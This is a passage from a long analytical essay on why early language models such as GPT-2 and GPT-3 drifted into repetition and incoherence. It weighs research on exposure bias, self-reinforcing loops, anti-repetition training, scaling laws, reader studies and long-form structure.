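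Fridman, the interviewer, asked whether a model might also be pulled back toward the truth, since its training text is presumably mostly true. LeCun answered that developers can train a model to handle perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the rest is too varied to cover. Translating a few words of a question into another language, he said, can turn a good answer into nonsense. This is a different objection, about unfamiliar questions, on which a model can go wrong in its first sentence. It has no bearing on whether answers to familiar questions get worse as they get longer.

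The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. In the debate that follows *Contra LeCun*, one participant says that LeCun is simply wrong, because *inner monologue*, letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers, works. Such a model can write a wrong result, notice it, and replace it with the right one, so the probability of ending up wrong rises and then falls. The model still writes the monologue one token after another, so this is a counterexample from the same design that LeCun called doomed. In the picture of the tree, a text that contains a mistake followed by its correction has left the correct answers for good, but most readers would accept it as a correct answer.

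Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a model of two states, on track and off track. Suppose that a text on track goes off with probability $e$ at each step, and that a text off track comes back with probability $r$. Starting on track, the probability of being on track after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^t$$

With $r=0$, this is LeCun's formula again. With $e=0.01$ and $r=0.1$ (invented numbers), the probability levels off at 91% however long the text becomes, whereas without recovery it falls to 0.004% by step 1,000. The 91% includes texts that went wrong earlier and recovered, while the 0.004% counts only texts that never went wrong. The later state is usually what matters in a conversation or a piece of reasoning, but it may not be for an agent that has deleted the wrong files.

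Miranda proposes measuring which curve fits real systems by using a hard checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean, which can reject a bad step so that the model tries again. The post reports no results from this test.

The same debate produced a more careful version of LeCun's argument, which does not depend on permanent errors. If a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, a typical text of $n$ tokens from the model is less probable as human writing than a typical human text, by a factor of about $e^{-n\tau}$, where $\tau$ measures the difference. The longer the model writes, the less its context resembles anything in its training data. The essay's author replied that this is true of almost any two different processes, and that nobody needs a model to reproduce one of the texts a particular person would have written. Two competent novelists would also diverge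 by this measure. A growing $n\tau$ does not establish whether each new sentence makes sense given the ones before it, which is what matters.

### Training on human text, writing on from its own

During training, a language model predicts each token from human writing. When it generates text, it predicts each token from a context that increasingly consists of its own output. Researchers call this mismatch, and the damage they suspect it causes, *exposure bias*. The mismatch can cause problems if the model's output differs from human writing in ways that affect its predictions. An early mistake, for example, puts the model in a context it never saw in training, where it is more likely to make another.

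The idea comes from machines that learn by imitation. *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias* (Chiang and Chen, 2021) traces it to a self-driving vehicle of 1989. A program that has only watched good drivers has rarely seen a car drifting off the road, so it may not know how to steer back. In the worst case, a single mistake makes every later step bad. If the probability of a first mistake at each of $T$ steps is a small number $e$, the expected number of bad steps is then about $eT^2/2$, so a drive ten times as long has about a hundred times as many bad steps.

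To test whether exposure bias caused GPT-2's loops, Chiang and Chen gave the model the first 50 tokens of web pages to continue. With greedy decoding, about 93% of the texts ended up in loops. They counted two copies of a phrase as a loop, which was a looser definition than Holtzman and colleagues used. They reasoned that if exposure bias was the cause, GPT-2 must have been making mistakes before the loop began, and those mistakes must have been serious enough to put the network in an unfamiliar state.

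For the first condition, two authors compared 50 machine passages, cut off just before the loop, with the human originals. Without knowing which was which, they picked out the machine's version 78% of the time. When the passages included the first occurrence of the phrase that later repeated, they were right up to 92% of the time. The machine text was often less informative or less relevant to the opening. These numbers are rough because the sample was small and the authors did the judging themselves.

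For the second condition, they looked at *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token when making a prediction. They counted how many states from human text lay close to each state from machine text. Under greedy decoding, the count fell quickly as the text went on, which suggests that the text was becoming unlike what GPT-2 was trained on. Under the sampling rules, the count fell only slightly, and fewer than 1% of the texts looped.

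That last result is a problem for the explanation. GPT-2 also wrote the sampled text, so if continuing its own text were enough to derail it, sampling should have derailed it too. Chiang and Chen concluded that exposure bias is probably a partial cause of degeneration, and is less likely to cause the problems that occur under sampling. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that GPT-2 could not recover from the kind of text that greedy decoding produces.

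There is also evidence that models learn to repeat early in training. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and examined its predictions after human-written text. Early in training, its top prediction was a word already in the passage at about 90% of positions. This share fell with further training, but when predictions on unseen text stopped improving, the point at which developers would normally stop training, the model still predicted far more repetition than the human text contained. Exposure bias can't explain this, because the model's input was human text rather than its own output. Copying seems to be an easy pattern that networks learn early and unlearn slowly, though 1,000 passages is very little text, and Guan and Huang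 caution that much larger models may behave differently.

### How a loop tightens

*Learning to Break the Loop* measures what happens once a repetition has begun. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model of 750 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large, on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random words, and repeated each one up to 100 times. They fed the resulting text to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

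Suppose a text repeats the sentence "I love oranges." The model assigns a probability to "oranges" after "I love" in the first copy, and after "I love oranges. I love" in the second. Xu and colleagues compared the two probabilities and found that a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three groups of sentences. With more copies, the probabilities kept rising, almost without a dip, until they leveled off. They called this effect *self-reinforcement* and found it even in strings of random words.

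The probability of sentences that were likely to begin with rose faster and became very high after a few copies. Chiang and Chen had seen a similar difference in GPT-2. They placed a sentence in the context one to three times and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the next stretch of text resembled it. For the opening sentences of ordinary articles, the score rose from 0.15 after one copy to 0.49 after three. For sentences taken from GPT-2's own loops, it rose from 0.45 to 0.89.

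These findings explain how greedy decoding gets stuck. It writes a sentence made of very probable words, which is the kind most easily repeated. If the next sentence begins the same way, the earlier copy makes the same continuation more likely, and greedy decoding takes it. With two copies in the context, a third becomes even more likely. Random sampling helps because it writes less probable sentences and because it will eventually choose a word that breaks the pattern. Unlike tosses of the biased coin in the previous section, a language model's choices affect one another, so each repetition makes the next more likely.

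Some of the rise is good prediction. A person who has read "I love oranges. I love" will expect "oranges" more than someone who has read only "I love", and a string of nonsense that has already appeared 50 times is likely to appear again. Xu and colleagues compared each probability with its starting value rather than with what people write in the same situation, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how much of the increase is a mistake. The model's output is better evidence of a fault, because under greedy decoding it repeated the previous sentence far more often than Wikipedia text does, where this happens about 0.02% of the time.

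### Training against repetition

If self-reinforcement were part of next-word prediction, no training could remove it from a model that still predicts the next word. Researchers have tried two methods of removing it from models like GPT-2.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed teaching a model what not to write. *Unlikelihood training* adds to ordinary training a penalty for probability given to a set $C$ of unwanted tokens, which *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) writes as

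$$L=-\sum_{c\in C}\ln\big(1-P(c\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\big)$$

To discourage repetition, the set of unwanted tokens $C$ contains every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gives an unwanted token a probability of 10%, and 2.3 if it gives it 90%. A second version works on whole sequences. The model writes a continuation, and training lowers the probability of any token in a phrase it has repeated. This partly closes the gap between training and use, because the model now learns from its own text.

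Xu and colleagues aimed at self-reinforcement directly with a method called DITTO. They took a sentence from the training data, repeated it until it filled the model's input, and trained the model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. If $P_n$ is the probability of a token in copy $n$, the penalty is

$$L=-\ln\big(1-\lvert P_n-\lambda P_{n-1}\rvert\big)$$

The loss is smallest when $P_n=\lambda P_{n-1}$, where $P_n$ is a token's probability in the nth copy. In the main experiment $\lambda$ was 0.5, so a token with a probability of 40% in one copy should have 20% in the next, then 10%. The researchers mixed this training equally with ordinary training so that the model would still learn to repeat names and set phrases where people do.

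Each trained model then continued Wikipedia passages by 100 words using greedy decoding. MAUVE measures how closely the machine's texts, as a group, resemble human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity is measured on human text, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeated four-word phrases | Repeated sentences | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 | 25.68 |
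| Unlikelihood, single tokens | 28.3% | 7.4% | 0.57 | 26.98 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 | 25.95 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 0.77 | 24.33 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | | |

The fuller version of unlikelihood training almost eliminated repeated sentences, but its text often had little to do with the opening, which explains its middling MAUVE score. DITTO left more repetition but produced better text. People preferred DITTO's greedy output to that of unlikelihood training 65% of the time, and to the ordinary model's 84% of the time.

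Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with copied sentences on the newly trained models. After unlikelihood training, the probabilities still rose with almost every copy, so the method had made loops rarer without removing what drives them. After DITTO, the probabilities fell quickly as the sentence was repeated. That model still predicted the next word and wrote one word at a time, and it had become slightly better at predicting human text. Writing one word at a time therefore does not make self-reinforcement inevitable. Models learn it from ordinary training, and further training can reverse it.

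Changing the decoding rule, though, helped more than changing the training. The ordinary model scored 0.94 on MAUVE under nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$, and only 1.4% of its four-word phrases were repeats. DITTO reached 0.77 under greedy decoding. Combining DITTO with nucleus sampling raised the score only to 0.96, although people still preferred the combination's output to the ordinary model's in 65% of comparisons. Because DITTO learned from exact copies of single sentences, the experiment doesn't show whether it would help with text that repeats the same point in new words.

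### What the view predicts for longer outputs and agents

Each version of the view implies a different relation between task length and success. Suppose that a system completes 80% of tasks that take 100 steps. If its errors are independent, permanent and equally likely at every step, it should complete 64% of tasks with 200 steps, 41% with 400 and 11% with 1,000. Under exposure bias or self-reinforcement, each mistake makes the next more likely, so success should fall faster than that. If the system can repair its errors, success should fall more slowly. The comparison is fair only if later steps are no harder than early ones, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory than in real work.

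An agent's context contains both its own writing and outside material, such as error messages and file contents. If the trouble comes from a model reading its own text, outside material should help, and so should deleting failed attempts from the context or restarting from a short summary. A larger context window might do harm by keeping old mistakes in the context for longer. Marcus's argument implies a different weakness, which is that an agent without a lasting model of its situation should lose track of what it has already changed. Such an agent should do better if it rereads the files before each action than if it relies on its earlier account of them.

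LeCun's formula is much less discouraging for long tasks when an agent can check its work along the way. At 99% accuracy per step, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If the task is divided into 20 stages of 50 steps, each stage succeeds 60.5% of the time. If a test also catches every failed stage and restores the state from before it, the agent needs about 33 attempts at stages, or some 1,650 steps, to finish the task. Errors are as frequent as before, but they no longer accumulate. This depends on the test catching every failure, because any mistake it misses carries into every later stage.

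## The view that the models were too weak and scale cured them

On this view, GPT-2 was incoherent because it was too weak. It could write good sentences, which depend mostly on the few words before them. Remembering that an article is about whales, or that Gimli fought in the battle, depends on words much further back, and a small network may have no capacity left for them. A larger network with the same training and sampling rule would keep track of more, and as networks grew, incoherence would appear only in longer and longer texts.

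OpenAI tried a much larger model with GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 has much the same design as GPT-2 and also learned only to predict the next token, but it has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many.

### Small improvements in prediction

Earlier that year, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how prediction improves with size. They trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text and recorded the *loss*, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. With enough training text, the loss of a network with $N$ parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens) was close to

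$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 16%. The formula gives a perplexity of about 17 for a network with 100 million parameters and about 10 for one with 1.5 billion.

A small drop in loss can make a model's text much more coherent, because the words that hold a story together make up very little of what the loss measures. Suppose that two tokens in a 200-token passage depend on who did what earlier, and that the model gives the right token a probability of 50% each time. Predicting both with certainty would lower the average loss by only $2\ln 2/200$, or about 0.007, which is 0.3% of the total for a model of GPT-2's size.

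Training rewards whatever lowers the loss most, so a network should learn common short patterns first and rare long ones last. In their own runs, Kaplan and colleagues saw networks learn short-range information early and longer-range connections only later. A larger network learns more of the rare, long patterns.

The same arithmetic raises a problem for the view, though. By the formula, a network only 4% larger would lower its loss by that 0.3%, but the improvement need not fall on the two tokens that matter. OpenAI's researchers listed among GPT-3's limitations that training gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance.

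### How much the earlier text helps

Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss at each position in the 1,024-token window to find out how networks of different sizes use earlier text. The number of preceding tokens rises from zero at the first position to 1,023 at the last. Within one network, the loss fell smoothly with position. Larger networks had a lower loss at every position except the first, and their loss also fell more steeply, so they gained more from earlier text.

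Architecture mattered as well as size. LSTMs are an older type of network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text. They predicted tokens early in a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained networks with a window of just eight tokens. Even fairly small ones predicted the first few tokens better than the largest network with the full window, because all their capacity went to those positions. This is good evidence that capacity was scarce, since having to handle long texts made a network worse at handling short ones.

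The benefit of context also depends on the material. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports a similar curve for the frames of a video, but not for the pixels of an image, where the hardest ones to predict are the first and those near the center. More recently, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) has tried to explain the benefits of scale through the use of context. If $L_n$ is the loss when the model sees the $n$ previous tokens, and $\Delta_n$ is the change from letting it see one token further back, then

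$$L_n=L_0+\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_n$$

Each $\Delta$ is negative if the model can use the extra token. The theory concerns how the loss falls as a model becomes able to use longer stretches of text. It assumes that human text itself keeps getting more predictable with more context, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

None of these curves measures coherence directly. By token 1,000, the context has also established the topic, the style and the likely names, which lowers the loss whether or not the model keeps track of who fought in which battle. LAMBADA comes closer by testing whether a model can supply the last word of each of 5,153 passages. People need at least 50 tokens of context to guess that word. Radford and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest GPT-2 to 55%, 60% and 63% for the larger ones. GPT-3 reached 76%.

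Critics had argued that growth by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", noting that one earlier record-holder was twice the size of another but scored only 1.5 points higher. GPT-3 was ten times as large as the previous record-holder and beat it by eight points, or about 2.4 points per doubling. Parts of the test had leaked into GPT-3's training text, but its accuracy on the unaffected passages was within half a point of its score on the whole test.

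LAMBADA measured more than memory. Radford and colleagues noticed that most of GPT-2's wrong answers were valid continuations of the sentence but not valid final words. When OpenAI added solved examples to the prompt to make clear that one final word was required, GPT-3's accuracy rose to 86%. The same prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. Larger models were better both at using the passage and at working out what the task required.

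### Telling machine articles from human ones

OpenAI's researchers also tested whole texts. They gave eight models of different sizes the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site Newser and had each model write the articles, at about 200 words each. About 80 Americans per model read a mixture of human and machine articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. In the table, guessing would score 50%, and answers of "I don't know" do not count.

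| Model | Parameters | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 160 million | 86% |
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% |

Readers trying to tell the full GPT-3's articles from human-written ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, although they spent more time on each article than they did with the smaller models. Their accuracy was also 52% for articles of about 500 words, compared with 88% for a control model that wrote without seeing the title and with extra randomness.

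All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of sources and had a window of 2,048 tokens. This makes the experiment the cleanest evidence that size alone improved the writing, although the largest model also took about 1,400 times as much computation to train as the smallest. Most of the improvement came between 125 and 350 million parameters, and accuracy then hardly changed until the model had 13 billion.

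But the readers were judging whether a text seemed human, and a text can seem human without making sense. The article they misjudged most often, which only 12% recognized as machine-written, is about a split in the United Methodist Church. It begins by announcing a new denomination that will be theologically and socially conservative, but a few lines later the people founding a new denomination are those who opposed stricter rules against LGBTQ clergy. The article they identified most often, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix, contains "you can change your mind" three times in a row, yet only 61% recognized it as machine-written.

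In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed 780 people short stories, news articles and recipes, each cut off soon after 100 words. Readers told GPT-2's texts from human ones 58% of the time and GPT-3's 50% of the time. For stories alone, accuracy dropped from 62% to 48%. In a sample of the reasons readers gave, 47% concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only 25% concerned meaning. Advice and practice examples raised accuracy to 55% at best. Fluent prose can therefore hide the faults that matter here, and a text of 100 words gives a model little room to become incoherent.

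GPT-3 was a hundred times as large as GPT-2 but still had all four of the smaller model's failures, in a milder form. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, says that samples still "start to lose coherence over sufficiently long passages", contradict themselves and sometimes contain sentences or paragraphs that do not follow. They also repeat themselves "semantically at the document level", which means making the same point again rather than repeating the same words.

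### Longer windows and later training

A model cannot stay consistent with text outside its context window. GPT-3's window was twice as long as GPT-2's, and the leading models of 2026 accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. People who worked with GPT-2 soon ran into the limit. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, a tutorial begun in 2019, advises against padding lines of verse with spaces, because they use up a narrow window and the model has no other memory.

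Longer context windows made long coherent texts possible, but they can't explain why short texts improved. In the readers' experiment, the smallest and largest GPT-3 models had the same size window, and their articles filled only a fraction of it.

Training on instructions and human preferences is a stronger rival to size as an explanation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI had people compare outputs for the same prompt, then used their preferences as a reward signal to train GPT-3 further. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably. The method should also improve coherence, because a person comparing two answers will usually reject one that loops or wanders off topic, even if the fault is in only two words out of 200 and would hardly change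 the average loss.

This kind of training may also bring out an ability the model already had. A model trained to imitate the whole web also learns to imitate careless and confused writing, and it has to infer from the prompt what kind of text to produce. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and continued with replies and further tweets, which a reader would have called topic drift. The researchers fixed this by putting three news articles before the prompt, without changing the model.

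John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave another example in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. About 30 training examples in which the model explained that it couldn't do such things fixed most of this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the model much about the world, so they probably changed how it used what it already knew.

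### What people expected

Kaplan and colleagues forecast in January 2020 that larger models would keep getting better, but they gave no dates and left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on real tasks. They warned that a smooth curve can hide sudden changes in ability. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right, while the full model got nearly all of them right. This weakens Gary Marcus's argument from the trophies, since a next-word predictor learned to add numbers once it was large enough. It doesn't fully answer the argument, because a written sum already contains its numbers, while a story about trophies requires the model to work out which numbers to add.

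The blogger nost argued in a July 2021 draft, *larger language models may disappoint you*, that size mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have. On this view, future models would be useful but "banal", no smarter in kind than GPT-2, and little would come of their abstract reasoning. The post quotes an opposing view from the essayist Gwern, who had once suspected that models might be too small to learn more than surface patterns. Gwern took GPT-3 as proof that they were large enough, and asked what a further 30% drop in loss would bring.

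Nost was wrong about reasoning, and by November 2021 no longer stood by everything in the draft. But the two positions differ less on coherence than they seem to. If a small model contradicts itself once in 20 sentences and a large one once in 2,000, the large model hasn't learned a new kind of skill, but it can write a whole story without a visible mistake. Removing noise would be enough to make the old failures disappear from ordinary use.

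People who needed long texts were more cautious. In 2022, a developer at a company that wrote fiction with language models described GPT-3's trouble with a character called Sally, who has no arms. The narrator passes several friends, each of whom waves hello, and then Sally waves too. GPT-3 gave "waved" a probability of only 35%, but the sampling rule picked it. The pattern of waving friends had outweighed the stated fact. The developer advised people to stop expecting self-consistent text for the next year or so, but thought coherent long stories might come within a few years through more data (especially images and video), better decoding, and tools for finding and switching off the parts of a network that copy patterns. The timing was reasonable, but the list left out training on human preferences, which OpenAI had described earlier that year.

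Schulman made the most specific forecast in May 2024, when Patel suggested that models could work coherently for about five minutes. Schulman expected that within one or two years they would carry out whole coding projects, writing, testing and revising the files. Coding agents were doing this within that time, and the tasks they can complete have kept getting longer. He expected the improvement to come partly from training models on long tasks instead of single steps, and partly from stronger models being better at recovering from errors, rather than from size alone.

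Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers behind GPT-2, has also become more doubtful about the benefits of scale. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted that making models another hundred times larger would help but not transform what they can do.

### What else changed along with size

The claim that scale cured incoherence can mean several things, because developers changed model size, training text, context window and post-training at about the same time. The training text may have mattered more than it seems. The enlarged version of GPT-2's training set held 16.2 billion words in 20.3 million documents, an average of about 800 words each. Documents that short contain few examples of a story carried through to a distant end. GPT-3's training mixture added two large collections of books, which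 supplied 16% of its training examples.

The evidence that scale cured incoherence is therefore strong for short texts but weaker for long ones. OpenAI's comparison of eight models isolates size, but it measures whether short news articles fool readers. The improvement that needs explaining is in long stories, arguments and conversations, and it appeared in models that differed from GPT-2 in all these ways. To separate the causes, researchers would have to count each kind of error in long texts by models that differ in only one respect, such as a base model and its instruction-trained version using the same sampling rule.

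### What the view predicts for agents

If breakdowns come from weakness, a stronger model should break down later in a run, and less often at any given length. Agents that now fail after a day of work would be like GPT-2 after three paragraphs, and stronger agents should fail only on longer tasks, then rarely on those too. Users might not notice the improvement, because they tend to give better agents harder and longer work. The share of runs that break down could stay the same for years while tasks grew from hours to weeks, so a fair measurement has to test different models on the same tasks.

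The change could also come in jumps. Schulman said people probably use the same mental abilities to plan for next month and next year, since language can describe both. If models work the same way, one that reaches a certain level of ability might suddenly handle much longer tasks. Schulman also expected other weaknesses to remain after that, which would still get models stuck or lead them to make worse decisions than a person would.

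The view would be hard to defend if large and small models with the same training broke down after the same number of steps. It would need revising if a modest amount of training on long tasks removed breakdowns that a tenfold increase in size had not. Size would still matter, since Schulman expected stronger models to need fewer examples of recovering from mistakes, but it would not be enough alone.

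## Which faults faded, and whether scale, training or sampling removed them

OpenAI asked readers of GPT-3's articles only whether a person or a machine had written them, a question they could answer without noticing any of the four failures. For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), Dou, Forbes and colleagues paid readers to mark each faulty stretch and explain what was wrong with it. With their method, Scarecrow, each kind of fault can be counted separately.

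### Marking the faults in a paragraph

Every text began with the first sentence of a news article from January 2020. Either a model or the original journalist wrote the next paragraph, which was 80 to 145 tokens long. Ten trained readers, who did not know who or what had written it, marked problems in each paragraph and sorted them into ten types. Two types, technical jargon and claims that a reader would have to look up, are not errors. The readers made about 13,000 annotations of 1,300 paragraphs and marked more than 41,000 stretches of text.

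In their main comparison, Dou and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL (the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters), GPT-3, and Grover, which has the same design and size as GPT-2 XL but was trained on news articles. All four used nucleus sampling with $p=0.96$, a temperature of 1 and no frequency penalty. They then measured the share of tokens that readers had marked.

Larger models made fewer factual mistakes, violated common sense less often and wrote fewer incoherent sentences. The label "incoherent" covered confusing sentences that fit no more specific error category, such as one in which a woman gives her children cheese toast and draws a map of it on her own toast. Grover also made fewer of all three kinds of error, so training on the right kind of text also helped.

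Repetition, drift from the prompt and self-contradiction did not fall steadily. A single paragraph was too short to show much loss of thread.

### Repetition under different decoding rules

At the shared settings, GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as the smaller models, but each repetition covered more text. GPT-2 Small repeated words within a phrase, as when it wrote that dogs "are starting to start", while GPT-3 kept returning to the same idea. In one paragraph it advised against thinking about how to be more productive, then advised thinking about how to be productive right now.

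Dou and colleagues also ran GPT-3 with other decoding rules. Readers marked more errors in its greedily decoded text than in sampled text from GPT-2 XL, a model with less than a hundredth of its parameters. Adding a frequency penalty of 1 to greedy decoding gave GPT-3 the fewest errors of any setting they tried, about as many as readers marked in text by human journalists. The penalty reduced errors at every temperature and every value of $p$ they tried. More randomness reduced errors without the penalty but increased them with it.

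Holtzman and colleagues had correctly predicted that size would not cure repetition. But GPT-3's best paragraphs came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, applied after the repetition penalty. This conflicts with their explanation that human writers avoid the most predictable words, which implies that any text built from the most likely words should be poor. In texts this short, greedy decoding seems to have done harm mostly by causing repetition.

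GPT-3 matched human writers less closely in real errors than in marked ones. One of the researchers checked 160 marks, half from GPT-3's best setting and half from the journalists' articles. After excluding stray web-page text and weighting by error type, the researchers estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were real errors, compared with 9% on human text. For the same number of marks, GPT-3's paragraphs therefore had about five times as many real errors.

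Dou and colleagues never varied the decoding rule for the smaller models. GPT-2 XL might also have improved greatly with a penalty, in which case GPT-3's size would explain less of the improvement. The penalty also probably doesn't explain why today's long texts are free of loops, because one this strong can leave a paragraph readable but would spoil several pages of ordinary prose.

### From repeating to inventing

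Stronger models repeat themselves less, even under greedy decoding. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) found that these models often make things up instead. The researchers wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each and prompted models to list 25 answers. One prompt began a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have five. Once a model runs out of correct answers, it can repeat itself, invent something or abandon the list. The researchers counted the first appearance of an answer as correct or invented, and any later appearance as a repeat.

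The models came from the Pythia, OLMo and Llama families, each released in several sizes. Pythia gives the cleanest comparison because its eight sizes were trained on the same data in the same way. Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, more invented ones and fewer repeats. The pattern remained when the prompt no longer asked for 25 items. As model size increased, repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, while invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

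Longer training had the same effect as greater size. After two to four billion tokens of training, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself. With more training, it gave more answers, both true and false. Instruction tuning moved most models further toward making up answers. Llama 3 70B instead stopped early or changed the subject more often, so it gave fewer answers of every kind.

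In another test, Ivgi and colleagues asked questions that had no correct answers. One asked for 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist who does not exist. Invented titles and names made up about 15% of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, and over 30% from the larger ones. None of the Pythia models declined to answer.

Random sampling had the same trade-off. At higher temperatures, Pythia's largest model repeated itself less, but it invented more and gave fewer correct answers, perhaps because sampling skipped some true answers that greedy decoding would have picked. Getting a model out of a loop this way doesn't give it answers it lacks. Nearly all the instruction-trained models also invented more when asked for only the facts they were sure of.

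Within a single output, the order was reversed. A list typically began with correct answers, then gave invented ones and ended in repeats. Ivgi and colleagues found this order far more often than chance would produce, with every model and set of questions they tested. This is partly true by definition, because an answer can't be a repeat until another answer has come before it. But models usually invented colors after running out of Olympic ones, when they could have started repeating "blue" right away.

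The decline was more gradual in biographies. Distinct tokens typically make up 70% to 80% of the total in Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens. In the weaker models' biographies, this share dropped below 50% after about 150 tokens. It also dropped in Llama 3 8B's biographies, but more slowly.

On questions like these, then, the fault changed form. The questions force some kind of failure, however, since no good list of 25 Olympic colors exists, and a stronger model runs out of true answers less often because it has more of them to give. A list of false manga titles is also coherent as text, but it may leave a reader worse off than an obvious loop would, because spotting the false titles takes knowledge of manga. Ivgi and colleagues tested facts about the world and left open whether models treat facts established earlier in a story the same way.

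### Staying on topic without keeping order

In the Scarecrow data, drift from the prompt stopped improving with size, and GPT-3 did no better than the models with 1.5 billion parameters. Sometimes it produced the wrong kind of text. One article opened by asking whether the reader would rather be outdoors than stuck inside with ringing phones. GPT-3 added more questions, such as whether the reader could leave work at work, instead of starting the article. Training on instructions targets this kind of mistake directly, so it is a likelier explanation than size for the later improvement. The plateau may also be partly due to readers marking drift where there was none, since drift was the error they marked most often in the human articles too.

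Randomness made drift worse and repetition better, the same trade that GPT-2 had shown.

One paragraph isn't enough to judge whether a whole article is coherent. In *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, generated complete documents with pure sampling, and compared these documents with human ones in three respects.

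GPT-2 Small was good at reproducing which topics occur together. An article about a poet, for example, is more likely to mention publishers than football. On a measure of how unusual the mixture of topics was, GPT-2 Small's generated Wikipedia articles scored 123.3 and human ones 124.7. Articles from a copy of the model trained on medical papers scored 140.1. The measure would detect football in a poet's biography, but probably not an article in which whales turn into birds.

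The second was the order of sections. A classifier labeled each section by type, such as "background" or "reception", and the researchers calculated how surprising each type was given the one before it, based on the order that human articles follow. This measure is perplexity calculated over sections instead of words.

For the third, they took articles about films, replaced each name with the gender of the person named, and measured how surprising the resulting sequence of names and pronouns was. This shows, for example, whether a "himself" refers to anyone mentioned nearby. The table's figures for section order come from models trained without section titles.

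| Source of the articles | Perplexity on words | Perplexity of section order | Perplexity of names and pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | | 4.80 | 6.26 |
| GPT-2 Small | 15.84 | 5.47 | 7.22 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 13.32 | 5.58 | 7.64 |
| GPT-2 Large | 12.52 | 5.75 | 7.27 |
| GPT-2 XL | 11.99 | 5.56 | 7.62 |

Larger models predicted words better, but they didn't order sections or keep track of people any better. The most common ordering mistake was writing another section of the same type, a form of repetition that word-level penalties wouldn't catch. A limited context window doesn't explain the ordering problem, because section titles made a similar difference in articles whose neighboring sections fit in the window together.

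Leaving the section titles in the training text, a small change, brought the models' organization to about the human level, which thirteen times as many parameters had not done. All four sizes then scored between 4.67 and 4.90 on the order of Wikipedia sections, about the same as human articles. People who judged the organization of medical papers gave GPT-2 Small 0.71 without titles and 0.88 with them, compared with 0.87 for real papers.

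Deng and colleagues also built an artificial language in which they knew the correct probabilities. A transformer trained on it reached a word perplexity of 2.28, close to the ideal of 1.99, but its perplexity on the hidden sequence that governed the text was 64.8, compared with 44.3 for the real data. A model can therefore have low loss on words and still have poor structure, which fits the earlier calculation with two decisive tokens in 200. The experiments stop at 1.5 billion parameters and use pure sampling, which includes the unreliable tail, so they don't show how a much larger model or a truncated distribution would perform.

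### Contradictions need coherent text

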